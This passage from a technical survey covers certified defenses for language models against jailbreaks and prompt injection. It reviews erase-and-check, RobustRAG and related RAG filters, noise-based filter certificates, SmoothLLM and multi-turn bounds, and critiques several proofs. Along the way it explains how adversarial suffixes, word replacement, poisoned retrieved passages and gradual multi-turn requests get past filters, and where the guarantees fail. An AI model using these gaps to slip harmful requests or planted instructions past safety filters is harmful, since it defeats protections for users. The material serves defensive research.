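The certified detection rate is thus the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Measuring it requires no attacks, and the result is the same for every d and all three classes. The certificate also covers per-input attackers, who write a new addition for each prompt.

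Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a filter, detected 92% of the requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected all 120 requests held out of its training. These are also the certified rates. For comparison, they cite an earlier attack in which 20-token suffixes reduced GPT-3.5's refusals to as few as 16% of harmful requests.

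The perfect score comes from 120 test prompts, so it shows with 95% confidence only that the filter recognizes at least 97.5% of such prompts. The training requests came from the same list as the test requests, so the filter may do worse on other kinds of harmful requests.

### Why one flagged remainder is enough

Defenses that mask parts of an image use a similar idea, but they have to recover the right label from many. With prompts, the attacker gains only when a harmful prompt passes as harmless. Kumar and colleagues argue that a user has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, so the defense can flag a prompt if even one remainder looks harmful.

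A majority vote over the same shortened prompts would give a much weaker guarantee. Every token in the suffix adds one more version of the prompt that still contains part of the attack, and the filter may label all of these harmless. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the defense deletes up to d tokens, a vote can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 tokens for d = 20. The limit can be lower still, because a harmful prompt soon stops looking harmful as its own words are deleted. If the filter flags only four versions of a clean harmful prompt, counting the full prompt as a version, a vote can't certify more than three added tokens.

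### The number of checks

The defender only has to consider where the added text might be, not what it contains. This reduces 10⁹⁴ suffixes to 20 deletions, but the number of deletions grows quickly for the other two classes. The table gives the number of checks for an input of 30 tokens, including any the attacker added.

| What the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
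| A block of up to 20 tokens | 411 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 4,526 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 768,212 |
| Up to 20 scattered tokens | about 1.05 billion |

To cover up to three added tokens scattered through a 30-token prompt, the filter checks the whole prompt, then the 30 versions with one token removed, the 435 with two removed and the 4,060 with three removed.

With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. Their harmless test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so each check took around 3 milliseconds. At that speed, the 768,212 checks in the table would take about 40 minutes. Longer prompts need more checks for blocks and scattered tokens, but not for suffixes. An input of 1,000 tokens needs 21 checks for a 20-token suffix, about 20,000 for a 20-token block, and about 167 million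 for three scattered tokens.

Checking only some of the remainders saves time but weakens the guarantee. In one test, Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of them and still detected more than 90% of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens from a known attack program. But the original prompt is among the chosen remainders only about 30% of the time, so the proof guarantees only about 30% of the filter's accuracy. The other detections came from remainders that still contained part of the suffix. The attack program had optimized each suffix as a whole, and the suffix often stopped working when part of it was missing, but a different suffix might still work.

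### How false alarms add up

Each additional check increases the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions of a prompt are independent. With the 21 checks for suffixes, all versions pass with probability 0.99²¹, or 81%, so erase-and-check flags 19% of harmless prompts. With the 4,526 checks for three scattered tokens, it would flag practically all of them. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the filter could wrongly flag at most one in about 2,100 harmless texts for suffixes, and one in about 450,000 for three scattered tokens.

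A 1% error rate is realistic for current filters. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Over 21 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 2% for Llama Guard 4 and 37% for OpenAI's tool. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. All these tests used complete prompts, and a filter may make more or fewer errors on fragments.

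In practice, the errors aren't independent, because the 21 versions of a prompt share most of their words. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had also prepared both filters for fragments, by telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear or incomplete and by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. However, the harmless prompts were simple ones written by ChatGPT, about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie.

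Erase-and-check unavoidably raises some false alarms, however good its filter is, because its certificate covers every suffix. "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" is harmless, but it is also a harmful request followed by the suffix "shelter". If the filter recognizes the harmful request, erase-and-check must also flag the harmless one. The same applies to a prompt that quotes a harmful request and then asks why a model should refuse it.

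Adding text to a prompt does not always preserve its label. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A filter that lets such a prompt through is arguably correct, but under the theory this is a successful attack. Erase-and-check prevents it by flagging the prompt, which makes the system less useful without making it safer.

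### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the filter's decision, not the language model's answer. If the filter misses a harmful request in its original form, as Llama 2 did with 8% of them, the certificate doesn't cover any altered version of that request. Whether the language model then refuses depends on its own training.

The 92% average also applies only to requests from a fixed list. A real attacker can choose the wording, and may find one that the filter misses even with nothing added. Rephrasing is outside all three classes because it changes the original words instead of adding to them. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, note that the certificate doesn't apply when the harm lies in the wording as a whole, because no deletion then leaves a plainly harmful request. Token replacement also requires a different kind of certificate.

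The proof treats a prompt as a list of tokens, but users send text, which software then divides into tokens. Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space can change this division. If the last letters of the original prompt and the first letters of the suffix end up in the same token, deleting whole tokens can't recover the original exactly. The filter would probably still recognize a version with a letter or two missing or added, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Deleting characters instead of tokens would avoid this problem, but it would require several times as many checks for a suffix.

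### Prompt injection as a transformation

In the attacks described so far, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Erase-and-check doesn't help here because it is designed to detect a harmful request disguised by innocent-looking added text, and in a prompt injection the harm is in the added text rather than the request.

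Researchers have mainly certified systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a system searches a collection of documents or the web for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model together with the question. The model's input is then (q, p₁, …, pₙ), where q is the question and p₁ to pₙ are the retrieved passages. An attacker who controls k of the passages can produce any input in

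U(q, p₁, …, pₙ) = {(q, p₁′, …, pₙ′) : at most k of the passages differ from the originals}.

The new passages may have any content and length. They may contain instructions to the model or false statements, the latter of which researchers call poisoning. In a common variant, the attacker can't edit existing pages but can publish new ones. If k of these reach the top n search results, they push out the k lowest-ranked of the original n.

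Label preservation is more plausible for planted text than for suffixes, because the attacker doesn't change the question and so can't change its correct answer. The attacker also usually has to publish a page, and so commit to its text, before anyone asks the question.

### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG systems give the model all the passages at once, so a single planted passage can influence the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. An attacker with k passages controls at most k of the n answers, even with full knowledge of the question and the defense. (Xiang is also the first author of PatchCleanser.)

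For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose the attacker pushes out the k lowest-ranked of n passages. If the winning answer leads by more than k votes among the remaining n − k passages, the attacker can't change the result, because k new votes for the runner-up aren't enough to catch up. With ten passages and one corrupted, a vote of 6 to 3 among the other nine is safe, but a vote of 5 to 4 could end in a tie.

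An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is more powerful. Each rewritten passage can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2k among all n original votes. A deployed system can use the same threshold without knowing the correct answer. If the winner leads by more than 2k votes among the passages the system retrieved, removing up to k planted passages and restoring the ones they pushed out would not change the result.

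Answers in free text are harder to combine, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's methods counts keywords:

1. It extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
2. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
3. It gives the model the question and these keywords, without any passages, and asks for a final answer.

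Suppose the threshold is 2 and the attacker controls one passage. Of the nine answers from untouched passages, seven contain "Everest", three "Himalayas", one "Nepal" and none "Fuji". The system always keeps "Everest" and "Himalayas", since the attacker can't lower their counts. It never keeps "Fuji", because the attacker can raise its count only to 1. The attacker can decide only whether the system keeps "Nepal", so only two keyword lists are possible, although the attacker can choose from infinitely many passages. If the model answers correctly from both lists, the question is certified.

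Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of lists, and Xiang and colleagues count a question as uncertified when it has more than 15 such keywords.

Their other method generates longer answers one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so k planted passages can reduce the leading token's lead by at most k. In the method's simplest form, the attacker can't change the choice if the lead among the untouched passages is greater than k. A more cautious version requires a larger lead, and otherwise uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

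### Certified accuracy with one planted passage

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with ten passages, one of them corrupted. They used 100 questions from each dataset.

| Task | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 69–71% | 78–81% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 31–38% | 61–71% |
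| Natural Questions, short answers | 26–36% | 53–62% |

The ranges cover both models and, for short answers, both ways of combining them. With only 100 questions, each figure has a sampling error of up to about ten percentage points in either direction.

The certificates for short answers may be well below the true robust accuracy. On RealtimeQA, a prompt injection reduced an undefended Mistral-7B from 69% accuracy to 5%. With keyword counting as the defense, the model's accuracy was 72% under the same attack and 71% without one. The certified accuracy was 38%, so the true robust accuracy on these questions lies between 38% and about 71%. Part of the gap is probably because a certificate requires a correct answer from every possible keyword list, including lists that no real passage would produce.

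Xiang and colleagues also had the models write short biographies, which another language model rated from 0 to 100. The guaranteed scores ranged from 39 to 51, compared with 62 to 71 without an attack. Two of the six guaranteed scores aren't true guarantees, because there were too many possible texts to rate and the researchers rated only a random sample.

Answering from each passage separately took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in most tests. The increase is less than tenfold because each passage is much shorter than all ten together. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted, and reaches zero when five of the ten are. No method that relies only on the passages could do better at that point, because the attacker can supply as much evidence for a false answer as there is for the true one.

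### Questions that need several passages

Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. For example, a model may need one passage about each of two film directors to find out which was born first. If it reads the passages separately, it can only reply "I don't know" or guess. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *RAGSentinel* by testing several defenses on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from different articles. Their own method, RAGSentinel, removes suspicious passages and lets the model read the rest together. The table shows accuracy without an attack and, in brackets, how often the model gave the attacker's answer when one of ten passages was poisoned.

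| Model | No defense | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73% (60%) | 57% (30%) | 68% (9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% (51%) | 55% (23%) | 61% (6%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71% (61%) | 55% (34%) | 69% (11%) |

RobustRAG lost 16 to 21 percentage points of accuracy on these questions, compared with 6 to 11 on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. It also stopped fewer attacks on HotpotQA. A likely reason is that many passages produce no answer on their own, which leaves few answers to outweigh the one from the planted passage. With Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers, the keyword threshold is at most 1 when five or fewer passages produce an answer, so a word that appears only in the attacker's answer passes the filter.

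RobustRAG can also divide the passages into small groups and answer from each group. In one test, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA. But ten passages make only four such groups, and each planted passage can corrupt a whole group, so certified accuracy falls.

No defense can guarantee a correct answer unless, for each necessary fact, the untouched passages containing it outnumber the attacker's passages. If only one passage gives a director's birth date, for example, an attacker who rewrites that passage can change the date, and the model has no other evidence to check it against.

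### Filtering first and reading together

Newer methods first select passages that seem trustworthy and then give them to the model together. This preserves more accuracy, but the methods' guarantees depend on stronger assumptions.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each passage separately and uses a second model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose passages the search engine ranked higher, since higher-ranked passages are harder for an attacker to plant.

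With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, this method answered 66.0% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack, compared with 66.6% for the undefended system and 60.4% for RobustRAG. When the top-ranked passage contained a prompt injection, the method scored 59.6%, the undefended system 31.2% and RobustRAG 57.6%. The difference between the method and RobustRAG was larger for biographies, where they scored 80 and 61 without an attack. Shen and colleagues didn't report results on questions that need several passages. In their experiments, they also discarded every passage that wasn't enough on its own for the model to answer, which may remove the passages such questions need.

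If the contradiction test never fails and fewer than half the passages are corrupted, the method keeps exactly the honest passages. For an imperfect test, the theorem applies only when at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and two kinds of error stay within limits. With two corrupted passages out of ten, the test must find false contradictions between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. If it misses 30% of the contradictions between honest and planted answers, the limit for false contradictions drops to about 0.7%.

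The contradiction model they used was wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. These scores give little reason to assume that the theorem's conditions hold, though they don't measure exactly the errors that the theorem covers. The theorem also applies only when the number of passages is "large enough", and gives no probability for ten passages.

RAGSentinel's guarantee has a similar weakness. The method measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model, and removes passages whose effect differs from that of the majority. Quan and colleagues prove that it removes all planted passages if these are in the minority and their effects differ enough from those of the other passages. The second condition is an assumption about the attack, whereas RobustRAG's guarantee, which is based on counting votes, holds whatever a planted passage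 contains. Quan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't access the separate model.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small sets of passages instead of single ones. It represents each set as a vector that reflects its meaning, then looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. This works only if most sets contain no planted passage. Ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 remain clean if two passages are corrupted, but only 21, less than half, if three are. With sets of three, two corrupted passages are already too many, because only 56 of the 120 sets remain clean. As with RobustRAG's groups, larger sets tolerate fewer corrupted passages.

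The theorem in PRA-RAG limits how far an attacker can move the vector for the selected text, but it doesn't guarantee the model's answer, which could change even after a small movement. Tan and colleagues also designed the method mainly to defend against false statements, not planted instructions.

RobustRAG's certificate covers both, but only for a system that only answers questions. The proof assumes that a planted passage can affect the outcome only through the answer the model gives after reading it. If the model can also send emails or open links while it reads, one planted instruction could trigger an action before the system counts any votes.

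## Prompts in which some words or characters are replaced

An attacker who replaces words in a prompt destroys part of the original. Erase-and-check can't recover it, because deleting the attacker's tokens leaves gaps where the original words were. The perturbation map for this attack is

U(x) = {z of the same length as x : z differs from x in at most d positions},

where each position holds a token or, in some papers, a character. For a 10-token prompt, GPT-2's vocabulary and d = 2, U(x) contains about 10¹¹ prompts. The certificates for this attack allow for a per-input attacker. They don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, which shift the rest of the text.

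In strong tests by Chen and colleagues, most fixed defenses refused close to 0% of harmful requests. Defenses that add random noise to the prompt still refused 62% to 88%. But randomness makes attacks harder to find, so the true robustness of these defenses may be much lower.

### A filter that reads noisy copies

Chen and colleagues certify a safety filter that works in three steps:

1. It changes each token of the prompt independently with probability β, either by masking it or by replacing it with a random other token.
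2. A language model tries to repair the noisy text.
3. A second model labels the repaired text harmful or harmless.

Let g(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x is labeled "harmful". The system flags x if g(x) is at least a threshold τ. For an unaltered harmful prompt, g(x) is called p_A. The certificate is a lower bound, p_adv, on g(x′) for every altered prompt x′ in U(x). If p_adv is at least τ, the system flags every such x′.

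### Filling a knapsack

As with the Gaussian certificate for images, the proof solves a knapsack problem to find the worst filter consistent with p_A. Every possible noisy text z is an item. Its weight is the probability that the noise turns x into z, and its value is the probability that the noise turns x′ into z. A filter selects the items it labels harmful. Their total weight must be p_A, and the worst filter minimizes their total value.

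Suppose there are only three noisy texts.

| Noisy text | Weight (probability from x) | Value (probability from x′) | Value ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

The greedy solution takes items in order of increasing ratio until their total weight reaches p_A. For p_A = 0.8, it takes all of A and two thirds of B, so p_adv is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Taking part of an item corresponds to a filter that gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

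As before, no method that uses only p_A can guarantee more than this, because the greedy selection is itself a possible filter. If the filter's output must be yes or no, it has to include all of B to reach a weight of at least 0.8, and the bound improves to 0.4. But solving this stricter problem exactly can require computation that grows exponentially with prompt length, so Chen and colleagues used the greedy solution in their experiments.

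### Random masking

With masking, the knapsack has only two kinds of items. Suppose x′ differs from x in d positions.

- With probability β^d, the noise masks all d positions. The resulting text is just as likely to come from x′, so its ratio is 1.
- With probability 1 − β^d, at least one of the d original tokens stays visible. The text can't come from x′, which no longer contains that token, so its ratio is 0.

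The greedy solution first takes the texts with ratio 0, which add nothing to the total value. If p_A is larger than 1 − β^d, it has to take the rest from the texts with ratio 1. This gives

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

The bound is weak because it must hold even for a filter that relies heavily on the words the attacker replaces. With β = 0.1, a filter that flags 95% of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt is only guaranteed to flag 5% after the attacker changes one token. If the attacker changes two tokens, p_A must exceed 99% for the bound to be above zero.

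### Random replacement

If the noise replaces tokens instead of masking them, every text of the right length can come from either prompt, so no ratio is exactly 0. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the noise turns a given token into a particular other one with a probability of about 2 in a million. For one replaced token, there are three kinds of noisy text:

| Token at the changed position | Probability from x | Probability from x′ |
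|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.9 | 0.000002 |
| Some third token | 0.099998 | 0.099998 |
| The attacker's token | 0.000002 | 0.9 |

For p_A = 0.95, the greedy solution takes the first row and about half of the second, so p_adv is 0.050002, compared with 0.05 for masking. For larger d, Chen and colleagues group the noisy texts by how many of the changed positions differ from x and how many differ from x′, which keeps the calculation short even though the number of texts is enormous.

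For the same p_A, replacement provably certifies at least as many tokens as masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Filling each mask with a random word turns masking noise into something very close to replacement noise, so a masked copy contains at least as much information about the original prompt as a copy with replaced words. The advantage of replacement shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two certified radii were equal in 11 of 12 comparisons.

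When p_A is exactly 1, the two kinds of noise give different guarantees, β^d for masking and 1 for replacement. But a filter reaches p_A = 1 under replacement only if it flags every possible text, including harmless ones.

### A threshold of 1 in 22,000

A masking certificate for d tokens requires β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ. The table shows the lowest p_A that satisfies this condition when β = 0.1.

| Replaced tokens | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
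|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 90.005% |
| 2 | impossible | 100% | 99.005% |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 99.905% |
| 4 | impossible | impossible | 99.995% |
| 5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At a threshold of 0.1, even one replaced token would require p_A = 1, which no finite number of samples can establish. More noise increases β^d but also hides more of the request. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 for a filter based on Llama-3-8B, the average radius with masking fell from 1.82 to 0.94 tokens.

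They therefore set the threshold at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the system flags a prompt if the filter flags about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies as harmful. This resembles erase-and-check, which flags a prompt if even one remainder is flagged. The threshold comes from a test on harmless prompts. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt, and if the filter flagged none of them, they could conclude with 99% confidence that it flags at most 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, of all noisy copies of that prompt.

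This doesn't show that false alarms are rare in general. Chen and colleagues used the same harmless prompts to choose the threshold, and the confidence level applies to each prompt separately. They had also told the filter to treat unclear requests as safe, which reduces false alarms. The low threshold also makes the system slow, because it has to check tens of thousands of noisy copies before passing a harmless prompt.

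The results depend strongly on the choice of threshold. Across three filters with masking, the average certified radius was 1.64 tokens at the chosen threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1.

### The certified radii

Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and estimated p_A from a million noisy copies of each. The table shows average certified radii for β = 0.1. In the last column, the noise replaces characters, so the radius is in characters instead of tokens.

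| Model used as the filter | Tokens, replacement | Tokens, masking | Characters, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |

All the experiments together took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

Masking is more practical than random replacement because it marks the missing words for the repair model. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o for the repairs and Llama-3-8B as the filter, masking achieved an average radius of 2.76 tokens, compared with 1.42 for replacement. With random replacement, GPT-4o tended to change too many words and often turned harmful requests into harmless ones.

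A second experiment imitates a suffix attack. The system keeps the first 10 tokens of the prompt fixed, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and adds noise with β = 0.25 to everything after those 10 tokens. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with replacement. These radii count replaced tokens within the padded region. They don't mean that the filter withstands every six-token suffix, because appending text also lengthens the prompt.

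The settings largely determine these radii. At β = 0.25, β^d is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for seven tokens and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for eight, and only the second value is below the threshold. Masking therefore can't certify more than seven tokens, and the average of 6.57 is close to that maximum. At β = 0.5, the maximum is 14 and the average was 12.35. At β = 1, the radius is infinite because the noise erases everything after the first 10 tokens and the filter classifies the prompt from those 10 alone.

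### When replacing words removes the harm

A larger certified radius is not always better. A filter that flags "Explain how to build a bomb" with a certified radius of 1 must also flag "Explain how to build a boat", which differs by one word.

Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit from this. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a harmful request harmless. A filter that always judges correctly can't have a radius above K − 1, because changing those K tokens produces a harmless prompt. In the example, K is 1 and the limit is 0. They estimated K for each of the 50 requests, and the limit averaged 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the maximum for a correct filter on these requests. The estimate is subjective, though, and no second group repeated it.

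A filter that makes mistakes can exceed the limit, as the system with GPT-4o as the repair model does with its radius of 2.76. GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context even after the words that made it harmful are gone. If the estimates of K are right, this system flags some prompts that are no longer harmful.

The noise also limits the certificate, because with probability β^K it masks all K critical tokens and leaves a correct filter with nothing to flag. So p_A is at most 1 − β^K, and the masking certificate requires β^d ≥ β^K + τ. This is possible only if d is at most K − 1, the same limit as before. The threshold τ lowers this limit only slightly for short requests, but by more for longer prompts. Chen and colleagues showed this by repeating each request several times, with β = 0.25 and Llama-3-8B as the filter. They calculated the limit under noise for random replacement.

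| Copies of the request | Semantic limit | Limit with noise | Certified, masking | Certified, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 4.20 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.90 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.84 | 6.62 |

The gap between the two limits grows from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the noise being more likely to remove essential information from longer requests. Their formulas suggest instead that the gap grows because additional copies make the noise less likely to remove every critical word, while β^d falls below the threshold at eight tokens regardless of prompt length. Repeated requests are also an artificial test, so ordinary long prompts may behave differently.

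Both limits concern methods that count changed tokens and use only p_A. More information about the filter, such as its scores on several related prompts, could rule out some of the worst-case filters and improve the certificate. Chen and colleagues suggest using such information in future work, but the greedy solution would then no longer be enough.

### SmoothLLM

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to SmoothLLM, a defense that Robey and others introduced in 2023. It adds noise to the prompts of the language model itself instead of a separate filter:

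1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each, either at random positions or in one continuous stretch.
2. The model answers every copy, and a classifier judges whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
3. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. Suppose k is 6 and a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 24 random characters in each copy, the chance that at least 6 of them lie in the suffix is 97.8%. Each copy is therefore safe with at least that probability, and a majority vote over several copies is safe almost every time.

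Nothing in the proof shows that a given suffix is k-unstable, and an attacker could look for one that isn't. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with 500 harmful prompts on two models of seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they describe the success rate after k random character changes with the curve

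0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The rate falls from about 30% with no changes to 4.4% after six character changes, then levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. When the changed characters are adjacent, it levels off at 4.3%. No value of k satisfies the original assumption on these curves.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra make the weaker assumption that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For k = 6 and ε = 5%, each copy in the example is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggest 10 copies for the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time, but by their formula three copies already give 98.6%, and 10 give 99.998%.

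These percentages are too optimistic if some suffixes survive changes better than others. In the formula, ε must hold for the particular suffix in the prompt, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the rest never survive six. The average success rate after six changes is still 5%, but the defense would fail on about 5% of attacks however many copies it used, because a vote can't stop the suffixes that always survive.

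The weaker assumption also depends on how attackers behave. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured suffixes designed without regard to the defense and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to it. Their result is a forecast for attacks similar to those tested, not a bound on the worst attack. Chen and colleagues' character-level certificate doesn't need this assumption, but it covers fewer than four characters on average and applies only to a filter's decision.

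### A proof that doesn't match its theorem

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger certified radii, averaging 14.6 tokens. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text. The system then makes many copies of each prompt, shows the model a random 70% of the user's tokens in each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The developer's instructions and the chat format stay visible in every copy, and the proof assumes that the attacker can't change them.

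Their proof follows the same logic as the masking certificate. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the r tokens the attacker changed. The attacker can influence only the other copies, so the share of correct votes falls by at most 1 − ρ and the share of wrong votes rises by at most the same amount. The correct answer is safe if its original lead is greater than 2 − 2ρ. The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ instead.

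If the attacker changes one token and the model sees 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3. The correct answer would then need a lead of more than 140 percentage points, which is impossible. So at this setting, the condition the paper actually proves doesn't certify even a single replaced token.

The theorem is false under its weaker condition. Suppose the model refuses every copy of a request in which the word "bomb" is visible. These make up 70% of the copies, and the model also refuses another 1% in which the word is hidden. Refusal then leads by 71% to 29%, a margin of 42 points, and the theorem requires only 40. But if the attacker replaces "bomb" with a code word that the model doesn't recognize, the model refuses only 1% of the copies.

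Even the theorem's condition can't produce a radius of 14.6. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies per prompt and a confidence level of 99.9%. With these settings, a model that is right on every copy has an estimated lead about 0.00014 below 1, so the condition allows at most seven replaced tokens. Another table gives a median radius of 8 for the same setting, which is also too high. The text and the tables also differ on other results. For example, SmoothLLM's certified accuracy for one changed token is 37.8% in the text and 72.1% in the table.

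Showing the model fewer tokens makes a valid certificate possible but lowers the model's accuracy. If the model sees 10% of the tokens, the condition from the proof allows a radius of up to six, compared with the reported median of 28. With 10% of the tokens, the model correctly answered 34.2% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens.

The paper also reports that a known attack succeeded on 84.2% of requests without the defense and on 1.2% with it. This measurement doesn't depend on the theorem, so the training method may still be useful. But the result doesn't rule out a stronger attack that would succeed more often.

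### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, an attacker can read each answer before writing the next message. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever happened before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. For p = 95%, this lower bound is about 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20. To guarantee 90% over 10 turns, p would have to be about 99%.

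Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, prove that the bound p^k can't be improved without further assumptions. Their example is a system that ignores earlier turns and is safe in each turn independently with probability p. To get a better bound for real conversations, they add two kinds of structure.

One approach divides conversations into "modes", or groups of similar conversation states. It estimates how likely the model is to remain safe within each mode and when moving between modes, then multiplies these probabilities along the worst possible path. The other approach uses "safety persistence", which means that with probability at least β (here not the noise level), the model stays safe in a turn and keeps at least a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe states. This gives a guarantee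 of β^k over k turns.

Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, β^k is never better than p^k, although they say it is when β is greater than p. Persistence requires the model to stay safe and to meet a further condition, so in the worst case it can't be more likely than safety alone, which means β is at most p.

Their combined bound has a similar problem. For any given path, it equals the modes-only bound multiplied by β once for each move between modes, so it can't be larger than the modes-only bound. Yet for Llama-2-7B over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the modes-only bound.

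For Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues give β as 0.79 and p as 0.78, which the definitions don't allow. The likely reason is that the numbers are estimates rather than true worst cases. They estimated β from 100 sampled inputs per mode, but the theorem requires a bound for every input the attacker could choose. The same concern applies to the main results, which put the guaranteed safety of GPT-4o at 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for 10.

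The theorem also covers only attacks that make up to five character edits to a given message in each turn. Real multi-turn attacks usually start with harmless questions and gradually move towards a harmful request, so their messages differ by far more than five characters.

Liu and colleagues tested a scripted version of such an attack. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn conversations and 62% of the 10-turn ones. They take this as confirmation of their bounds because every model's measured safety was higher than its bound. But a bound of 0 would also have passed this test, and a stronger attack could bring the five-turn figure below 55%.

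## What theory can promise for whole language models

A safety filter gives one of two answers, so learning bounds for yes-or-no predictors apply to it directly. A language model generates text, and a single prompt can have many acceptable replies. An attacker can also send it any prompt, not just a known request with a suffix or a few replaced words. The theorems for this setting either require impractical amounts of data or replace the language model with something much simpler.

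### How many labelled prompts a transformer needs

The learning bounds for committed and per-input attackers both depend on a VC dimension. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (June 2026) proves that a transformer with L layers, W parameters and an input of T tokens has a VC dimension at most of order L·W·log(TW). Some transformers of this size nearly reach the bound.

The input length T matters only through its logarithm. The upper bound depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons that decide which positions each attention head reads, and that number grows roughly like T³. The lower bound comes from constructing a transformer that uses its input as a lookup table. An input of 1,025 tokens can hold all 1,024 ways to label ten examples, so a single lookup can produce any of them.

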